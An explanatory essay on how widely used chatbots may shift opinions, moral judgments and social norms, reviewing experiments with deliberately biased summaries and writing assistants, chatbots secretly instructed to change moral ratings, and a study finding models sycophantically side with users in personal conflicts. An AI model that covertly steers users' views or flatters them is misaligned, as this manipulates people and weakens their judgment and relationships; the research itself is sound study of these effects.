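# How Widely Used Language Models Shape Shared Norms, and Who Could Authorize It

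## How a widely used language model can shape norms

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, check facts, rehearse awkward conversations and ask what they ought to do. A single exchange usually has little effect beyond the person who started it, but a handful of companies' models now take part in an enormous number of exchanges. Their answers follow patterns, such as frequent use of certain words, a habitual tone and a tendency to treat certain considerations as decisive. If users pick up these patterns even slightly and then talk to other people, the way a society speaks and what its members expect of one another could change without anyone intending it.

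### Opinions, attitudes, values and norms

An opinion is a person's judgment on a particular question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its center. An attitude is broader, a lasting like or dislike (of cars or city planners, for example) that influences many opinions. Values are even more general standards, such as honesty or security, by which a person ranks options across very different situations. Unlike these three, a norm can exist only in a group.

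The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms fits this subject best. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she argues that a social norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and expect enough others to follow it. She sets four conditions. People must know the rule and recognize the situations it covers. They must expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation). They must believe that others think they ought to follow it, and may gossip or worse if they don't (a normative expectation). Their preference for conforming must depend on these expectations. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso call the empirical expectation a first-order belief, about what people will do, and the normative expectation a second-order belief, about what people believe ought to be done.

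Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not anyone else does, so the habit is not a norm, however common it is. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Similarly, a moral conviction is not a norm if someone would act on it regardless of what others do. The shared expectation that people will act decently, and will think less of those who don't, is a norm.

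Some norms don't depend on disapproval. With fashions, and with conventions such as driving on the right, people mostly want to do as others do, so empirical expectations are enough. Much of language works this way. Other patterns look like norms but are what Bicchieri calls customs. A review of her later book *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines a custom as a set of similar actions that people each perform for their own reasons. So a word that a million people pick up separately from the same chatbot starts out as a custom. It becomes a norm when they begin to expect it of each other, and Bicchieri allows that customs can turn into norms over time.

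Her account also implies that a norm can differ from most people's private opinions. People may keep following a rule that most of them privately reject, because each assumes that the others still approve of it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A chatbot could therefore change many users' opinions without changing the norm. It might also change the norm without changing users' own opinions, if it changed their beliefs about what other people think, for instance by regularly presenting one position as the usual one. An experiment that shows a shift in opinion therefore does not by itself show a norm shift, meaning a lasting change in which words, opinions or moral standards are common or expected in a population.

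Wording matters because, on Bicchieri's view, people mostly follow norms in response to cues, without deliberating. She notes that beach posters in Italy ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals refer to "our" environment. The two pronouns evoke different norms. An assistant that drafts such a notice will use one or the other, and few of its users will have thought about which.

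### How a model comes to have a lean

A lean is a systematic tendency of a model's outputs toward some words, views or values over others, whether intended or not. It can enter at several points.

Training begins with a large collection of text from books, websites and other sources. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model assigns high probability to the words that come next in that text. If the collection contains "tax relief" ten times for every "tax cut", the model will, other things equal, favor "tax relief".

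Developers then train the model further on judgments about its answers. In one common method, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a scoring function, then adjusts the model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Some developers supplement the raters with another model that grades answers against written principles.

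This stage can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose they prefer a candid answer to a diplomatic one 55 times in 100, and the original model gave the two equally often. The usual scoring model converts the raters' 55-to-45 split into a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The adjusted model that best balances score against penalty then gives the candid answer with odds of exp(0.2/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the candid answer 88 percent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal balance, and the weight varies, so the figure illustrates a tendency and does not predict any given model's behavior.

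Finally, system instructions are text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. They can change a good deal about how the model behaves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) treats the context in which a company deploys a model as reshaping the preferences and values the model expresses. A developer policy is a choice made in training, written guidelines or system instructions that governs the model's behavior in every conversation it applies to.

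A model's political lean may come partly from the text it is trained on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in training data with those that models express on eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. That is high, but eight issues are few, and correlation alone cannot show that the text produced the stances. The study also suggests that how developers select their data may have only a limited effect on its overall political character. If so, rival companies' models could share a lean without any coordination, and users would not escape it by switching between them.

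### From a policy to a norm

An invented example shows how a policy could reach people who have never opened a chatbot. It has five steps.

1. *Policy.* A developer's guidelines tell the model to favor honesty over tact.
2. *Output.* Users ask for help declining wedding invitations. The model's drafts tend to give the real reason and leave out the polite excuse.
3. *Change in one user.* Someone sends a few of these drafts, finds that nothing terrible happens, and starts to think that excuses are slightly shabby.
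4. *Transmission.* Friends and relatives receive candid refusals, and some of them start writing the same way.
5. *Changed norm.* People come to expect a real reason. A vague excuse, once good manners, now looks evasive.

An incidental influence is a change caused by outputs that were not meant to persuade. The change in the user in this story is an example, since nobody tried to persuade anyone about excuses. Experiments with writing assistants and chatbots have measured such changes in opinions. A model's aggregate effect is the total change that all its interactions produce.

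Every step can fail. The guideline may barely alter the drafts, the user may rewrite them or forget them within a week, and the relatives may find candor rude and say so, which would strengthen the old norm. Strong evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the next. But a norm can change even if the user's own views don't. Someone who pastes in a draft without reading it closely still shows its phrases to other people, and those phrases shape what they expect. The process may also repeat, since the text that people write under a model's influence can end up in the training data of later models.

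Small effects can accumulate over time in one person or across many people. Somebody who consults a chatbot every day has several hundred exchanges a year. These could change the person a great deal if each left a lasting trace in the same direction, but not if each trace faded before the next arrived. Across many people, the total effect can be large even if no individual changes much. If one in two hundred of a chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users dropped the polite excuse, that would be six million people. Adding more people does not make the average change larger, but it matters whether their changes point the same way. Much of the effect of advice from a million different friends cancels out because the advice pushes in many directions, while a slant common to all of a model's answers does not cancel.

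### One source, many private conversations

A widely used chatbot can spread one set of phrases and judgments, as a newspaper with a million readers does, but its slant is harder to identify and dispute. Newspaper readers all have the same edition, so readers, critics and rival papers can point to its slant and respond. A chatbot's answers reach people one at a time, in reply to their own questions and in different words each time. A user who receives a candid refusal cannot tell whether everybody gets the same candor or only people who write the way she does. The pattern exists only across the whole collection of conversations, which no user has. Researchers can recover some of it by putting the same question to a model thousands of times, but this doesn't show what people really ask or what they do with the answers.

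In *Role Reversals*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Levin Brinkmann of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development acknowledges that the artifacts of daily life have always changed culture. He thinks the change is that technology now produces the artifacts itself, which allows finer-grained influence. Recommendation feeds already show each person something different in private, and the anthropologist Nick Seaver, quoted in the same article, regards their algorithms as participants in the making of taste. But a feed mostly selects among things other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes the sentences itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, the norms that interest researchers emerge from people's interactions without planning or design. A chatbot's influence starts instead with a developer's policy, which is planned even if its effect on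 norms is not.

Language models have many users by any count. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than a billion monthly users for the Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Companies count users differently, so The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* presents their figures alongside estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app.

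| Assistant | Latest company figure | Sensor Tower estimate of monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | about 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | over 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | – |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | – |
| Claude | none published | about 245 million |

These numbers can't be added together to get the total number of users, because many people use more than one assistant. A weekly count also leaves out some people whom a monthly count would include. The gap for Gemini deserves some caution because Google's own figure in May was 900 million, more than a third above the outside estimate.

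Users of the same app also don't all talk to the same model. Rijo reports that since October 2026, free Gemini accounts have had only the lightest version, while subscribers get the stronger ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, and a model's lean in English may not carry over into Arabic or Portuguese. Norms are also local. According to the review of *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri's fieldwork found that people care about the expectations of a particular group, their reference network, and that in some traditional households a mother-in-law's disapproval largely settles whether a woman breastfeeds from birth. A model with a billion users spread thinly across many networks might therefore change no norms, while one with a few thousand users in a single profession could change that profession's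 norms quite fast.

### Reading an effect size

Studies of influence usually ask people to place their view on a scale, then compare those who used a model with those who did not. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

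If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and people who used a chatbot average 52, the effect is 2/20, or 0.1 standard deviations. That is very small, since the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb counts 0.2 as small, and nobody would notice it in a friend. But the share of people with strong views, above 70, rises from 15.9 to 18.4 percent, which is about 1.3 million more people in a country of 50 million adults.

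The same 0.1 SD could mean that everyone moved by two points or that one person in ten moved by twenty, and a vocal tenth might change a norm more than a small shift in everyone that nobody notices. The size of an SD also depends on who is in the study. Among people who already largely agree, with an SD of 10, the same two points would be 0.2 SD. An effect measured minutes after a conversation may also be gone within a month.

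But if some of this influence lasts, and runs in the same direction across hundreds of millions of conversations, the combined effect might be wrong although no single conversation harms anybody. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that acts can be wrong because of what they do together, even when no one could perceive the effect of any single act. His cases concern pain and thirst, which almost everyone considers bad, whereas a changed norm might be an improvement. If this kind of influence does need permission, it is also unclear who could give it. The user with the wedding invitation chose to ask a chatbot for help, but her cousin, who got the candid refusal, did not, and he cannot opt out of how the people around him now talk.

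## How ordinary outputs shift a user's opinions

In most experiments on chatbots and persuasion, researchers instruct the chatbot to persuade. But ordinary outputs may also shift a user's opinions without any attempt to persuade her. An accurate answer about a strike in 1919 can stress some facts and leave out others. A user who accepts a suggested sentence in an email or essay may come to believe what she has written. She may also leave a machine's claim unchallenged when she would dispute the same claim from a friend.

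In some experiments on these routes, researchers ask a commercial model an ordinary question and show participants whatever it produces, so any effect comes from the model's default lean. In others, they give the model hidden instructions to favor one side. Only a default lean produces incidental influence in the strict sense. Experiments with hidden instructions show how much people's opinions would shift if a model were that biased, but not whether any model on the market is.

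### True facts with a slant

In February 1919, about 65,000 workers in Seattle went on strike for several days. An accurate paragraph about the strike could focus on what the strikers wanted or on what the city went without. Readers who had never heard of it might well feel differently about strikes in general depending on which version they read.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ordinary outputs shift readers' opinions. The study had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle strike and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group, chosen at random, read Wikipedia's accounts. Another read default summaries from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups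 read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberate slant, liberal for one group and conservative for the other. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67 (0.28 SD above Wikipedia's readers), and readers of the conservative ones averaged 3.36 (0.13 SD below). So GPT-4o's default lean had about half the effect of an intentional liberal slant. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect.

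This result is fragile. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they detected no effect of the default summaries in any of the three groups. The overall average can shift only if some readers' opinions do, so the groups may have been too small to show the effect. If they were of equal size, each comparison had roughly 160 readers in each condition, and a true effect of 0.14 SD would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. But a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, gave moderate support to no effect within the groups. The deliberately liberal summaries, by contrast, shifted opinions in all three groups.

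The experiment shows that GPT-4o's accounts left readers slightly to the left of where Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia isn't neutral either, so this doesn't settle whose account was fairer. The choice of events matters too. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team had picked events few people know about, and that famous ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect. This may limit the finding less than it seems, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

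Emphasis can shift people's opinions even when it gives them no new information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone shown a given topic saw the same twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

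The summaries added no information to the search results, but they shifted attitudes in their direction, by 0.25 SD for benefits and 0.27 SD for harms. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick out a chance result afterwards. Summaries of harms also changed people's stated intentions and policy views, while summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on either. Harms summaries changed attitudes more at the top of the page, where search engines usually put such summaries, than in the middle. Benefits summaries had the largest effect on people who knew little about the topic, which fits Karell's guess about famous events. Because the researchers deliberately biased the summaries, the experiment does not show that real search summaries are this one-sided.

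### Writing a view and then holding it

Experiments on how writing assistants affect their users' opinions start with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when assisting half of these writers, and bad when assisting the other half.

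On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences with no help from the assistant and accepted only 11.5 percent whole. Even so, those whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of them called it good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

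In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) applied the method to more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the details. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some had GPT-3.5 suggesting phrases in favor of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the writers with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point more favorable to testing than the unaided writers. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the shift.

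In the 2023 experiment, even the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions shifted toward its position. This shift is hard to attribute to the kind of person who declines suggestions, because people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of them. Those who accepted none should, if anything, have started out further from its position.

The second experiment had a better baseline because the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who wrote with its help moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while those who wrote unaided did not.

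Williams-Ceci mentioned three explanations to Dolan for why writing would shift opinions more than reading, but the experiments could not distinguish between them. People who have written something at odds with their views may feel the discomfort of cognitive dissonance and adjust their views to fit. People without a settled view may infer one from what they see themselves writing, as self-perception theory holds. Or the suggestions may fill working memory with one side's points, so that these come to mind first when people answer the survey, an effect psychologists call biased scanning. Biased scanning best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, since they never used the model's sentences in their own writing.

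Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed 19 participants' writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They then analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say, but these participants saw a suggested sentence almost as soon as they paused, and they turned to judging it. One complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

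Many participants kept any suggestion they did not disagree with. One had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Selective emphasis can therefore also work through writing suggestions, since each one can be defensible and still take the essay in a direction the writer had not intended. In the logs, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text taken directly from the assistant. Participants felt in control because they could always delete or edit the text.

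Few writers notice the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the 2026 experiments: a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty is unconstitutional. About three quarters of participants who had this kind of help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift in opinions. Recognizing a bias may not help much in conversation either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan chatbots moved users' policy opinions and budget choices, and recognizing the bias gave users little protection.

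Warnings can sometimes make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, a chatbot's open arguments against a misconception became less convincing when researchers told participants that it was biased against their party. A forewarned person may find an open argument easier to resist than a suggested phrase, which appears as the next part of her own sentence. People may also find hostility to their own party more alarming than bias in general.

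### Arguing back less

People who hear a view they disagree with usually start composing a reply, which protects the view they already hold. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on whether people do this less with machines. Participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a fellow participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position, so only the belief about the partner differed. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

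Participants in pilot studies described AI as hard to persuade, either because it has no real opinions or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people therefore see little point in trying to persuade a chatbot, and that not trying makes them more open to the opposing view.

These replies were arguments, so the experiments do not measure incidental influence. They are still relevant because they isolate a reluctance to argue with a machine, which users may bring to any exchange with one. Someone who doesn't respond to an open challenge is presumably no more likely to dispute a slant she has barely noticed. The experiments did not test this, though, and the effect may not extend to every topic. In a study covered by PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, talking to a model weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized it as AI.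 Perhaps people will defend a conspiracy theory to anyone, but will argue about exercise only with a person.

### From planted biases to default ones

The measured effects are all small to moderate, and almost all of them come from planted biases.

| Study | Lean | Task | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default | Read two history summaries | 0.14 SD |
| Shu and colleagues | Planted | Read two history summaries | 0.28 SD (liberal), 0.13 SD (conservative) |
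| Xu and colleagues | Planted | View a page of search results | 0.25 to 0.27 SD |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Planted | Write with autocomplete | 0.19 to 0.22 SD |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Planted | Write with autocomplete | Nearly half a point out of five |

The autocomplete experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary assistant shifts its user's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues set out to produce a strong bias, and raters judged that 86 percent of the model's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side. With only one hidden instruction at the start, the suggestions tended to switch to the writer's view whenever the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions may therefore reinforce what its user already thinks more than it pulls her toward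 a view of its own.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without planting any bias in them. In the study, 1,501 British writers set out their opinions on political proposals, and one of the models then produced another version from a rating, some bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. When asked to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, the writers left it unchanged 77 percent of the time, and they preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs came from a model, rated the writers as more politically extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8) from the AI versions than from the writers' own. The shifts were in the same direction for all three models.

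Writing help thus leans by default toward stronger opinions, rather than toward the left or right. If people come to hold the opinions they have put their name to, ordinary writing help could make users on both sides more certain of their views. But Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed.

Newer models might have more influence than those in the summary and autocomplete experiments, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Later models write better than GPT-3 did, and participants in *Reactive Writers* took polished sentences as a sign of expertise. One participant said this was why they had started to believe the sentences.

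### What one session leaves open

The experiments on summaries and autocomplete all measured people's opinions in the same session as the reading or writing. Even the one that also recorded opinions weeks in advance did not check them again weeks later. If each exposure to a lean shifts a user by *s*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next exposure, the total shift approaches *s*/(1 − *r*) after many exposures. With *s* at 0.14 SD, the figure for default history summaries, the total settles at about 0.16 SD if a tenth survives each time and at 1.4 SD if nine tenths do. A one-session survey estimates *s* but not *r*. The formula also assumes that every exposure bears on the same opinion and that people never tire of the message, which is unlikely over months. Karell's statement in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that modest effects "could compound"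 in frequent users is therefore a conjecture.

The settings were artificial in other ways. Researchers chose the topics, nobody could click on the mock search results, and paid participants had little reason to check anything. People who know they are in a study may also give the answers they think the researchers want, although only about 14 percent of Jakesch's participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. The surveys also asked participants only for their own opinions, and not for their beliefs about what other people think or expect, which Bicchieri's account of norms adds to private opinion.

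The effect may be smaller outside such sessions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which covert persuasion by an AI barely changed people's political views after two months.

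## How conversations shift moral judgments and value priorities

A conversation can change a verdict or a value priority. A verdict is a judgment on one case, such as whether a woman should take a better-paid job in another city when her partner wants to stay. A value priority is the weight a person gives to one value relative to another, and it influences verdicts on many cases. Someone who comes to give ambition more weight relative to attachment will probably judge the woman's choice differently, and also that of a colleague who misses a child's school play for work.

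Verdicts and priorities can change independently. The man might reverse his advice because he learns that rents in the new city are high, while his priorities stay the same. His priorities might also shift slightly without changing any verdict he gives that month. A lasting change in priorities could affect more norms than a change in one verdict, because it carries over to situations that nobody discussed with a chatbot.

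### Contradictory advice on one dilemma

Later research on chatbots' moral influence builds on an experiment from December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against. The researchers kept three of each and showed every participant one answer with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the bystander has to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

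Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favored it. Most people normally object to pushing the stranger, but most participants who read advice in favor of it found it acceptable. The advice had about as much influence when participants knew that a chatbot had written it as when the researchers attributed it to a "moral advisor". Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, yet the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read.

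The results cover only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the researchers counted only those who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had registered this rule in advance, but people who remember advice may also be the ones it impressed. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reported two follow-up studies of 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, including on some non-moral questions, but decisions driven by negative emotions were harder to shift.

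ChatGPT argued both sides of this question, so it didn't favor either one. Krügel and colleagues treat consistency as a basic requirement for a moral adviser. It probably is for a single user, but a consistent adviser would push all its users toward the same view.

### A chatbot instructed to change ratings

Chatbots can also shift people's judgments of more ordinary wrongs, at least when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the chats, the chatbot discussed the scenario with hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating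 below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

| Scenarios | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
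| Chat on a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants' views on punishment did not reliably shift with their moral judgments. Across both directions, the chatbot modestly changed how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved immediately after the conversation, but this effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers analyzed the directions separately, the only significant change was an increase at follow-up in the scenarios where the chatbot had argued for strictness. People may therefore come to judge an act as worse without wanting to punish it more, and a norm depends partly on what people are prepared to do to those who break it.

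The lasting effect is hard to judge because each person's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed them. Someone who gives an 8 on a whim will tend to give a lower number next time, and someone who gives a 2 will tend to give a higher one, even without a chatbot. This regression to the mean shifts ratings in the same direction as the persuasion. The table averages high and low ratings together, so its results for the neutral chats can't reveal this regression.

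Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral-chat scenarios into those with high and low first ratings. During the session, only the ratings of discussed scenarios changed, which suggests that discussing a scenario had an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, while those for discussed scenarios stayed where they were. The check compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. It doesn't establish how much of the difference at two weeks came from the chatbot.

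The effect sizes are also unreliable. The largest effect at follow-up is 2.069 SD in the abstract but 2.269 SD in the results section. Neither matches the usual calculation from the published ratings, which puts the 1.48-point rise at 1.65 SD using the standard deviation of the first ratings, or about 0.95 SD using the pooled standard deviation of the first and last. According to the abstract, the effect also grew over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction.

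The chatbot was also instructed to "subtly influence" the rating and never reveal the direction, so its effect was intended, as with a deliberately biased writing assistant. The neutral chats never touched on the scenarios, so they do not show what an uninstructed assistant would do either.

### The principles behind many verdicts

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the moral values underlying people's individual judgments. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and another to reason as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall results. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they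 judged them alone once more.

In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act prevents something worse, so utilitarian and deontological principles conflict. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify a similar harm, so both principles condemn it. A person's utilitarian score, *U*, is the share of harmful acts they reject when the principles agree minus the share they reject when the principles conflict. Their deontological score is the share they reject when the principles conflict divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts when the principles agree and five of the ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

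Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principle. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD on the deontological score and 0.98 SD on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Regression to the mean cannot explain these gaps, because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random.

But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their answers. In the second experiment, 274 people also rated 11 policies, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. Talking to the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and higher scores predicted less willingness to vote for each policy. Higher utilitarian scores were not consistently linked to willingness to vote for the policies. The estimate assumes that nothing else explains why people with high deontological scores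 disliked the policies, and participants rated the policies in the same session as the conversations.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Teng's and Lyu's teams both chose which way their chatbots would push people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes people's priorities when nobody has chosen a direction. They had 200 American adults read three real dilemmas in turn, each setting a person's own interests against obligations to others, and write advice to that person. In one, a 23-year-old who pays half the rent at home and looks after a younger sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

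For the second dilemma only, 150 participants talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended a decision or advocated a value, and their instructions named no values. The other 50 instead read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' outputs. This text only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

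After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. The questionnaire describes people who care about different things and asks participants how similar they are to each, on a scale from 1 to 6. Seven items concern a person's own interests, such as success and independence, and ten concern relations with others, such as tradition and care. The score for personal focus is the average of the seven minus the average of the ten, so rating everything highly does not raise it.

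All four groups began with a slightly more social than personal focus. After the conversations, personal focus rose relative to readers of the fixed text by 0.51 SD with ChatGPT, 0.46 SD with Claude and 0.37 SD with Gemini. Nearly all of this came from higher ratings of self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power in Schwartz's scheme, while ratings of concern for others barely fell.

By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero. The chat groups' scores fell, but about a third of the narrowing came from the control group's scores, which had been rising throughout. So both the people who had chatted and those who had only read still ended somewhat above where they began.

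Conversations with the three models shifted participants' priorities in the same direction without making participants detectably more alike. Each participant's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, and advice within a group did not become more similar. Participants' values did not converge on a common ranking either, although by the third dilemma the chat groups varied less in how sharply they ranked some values above others. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest convergence. Measuring only whether the advice became more similar would not have revealed the shift in priorities.

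The reason for the shift toward personal focus is unclear. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that commercial models express the values of Western, individualist societies. But participants who borrowed more of the model's wording did not shift more. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and no group discussed the dilemma with a person, so any lively discussion might have had this effect. Perhaps a conversation partner helping with someone's dilemma keeps returning to what that person wants, but the experiment did not test this.

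The researchers also did not score which option the advice favored, so the experiment shows that priorities changed but not whether verdicts did. Even a brief change in priorities could have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision during it. For example, a person might accept a job in another city while ambition matters unusually much to them, and still live there after the feeling fades.

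### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about their own quarrels, and the replies often flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

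The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot set to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Imagined conflicts produced larger differences. In messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault after the disapproving response, compared with 50 percent after the flattering one. People still rated the flattering advice as better and were more inclined to seek it again.

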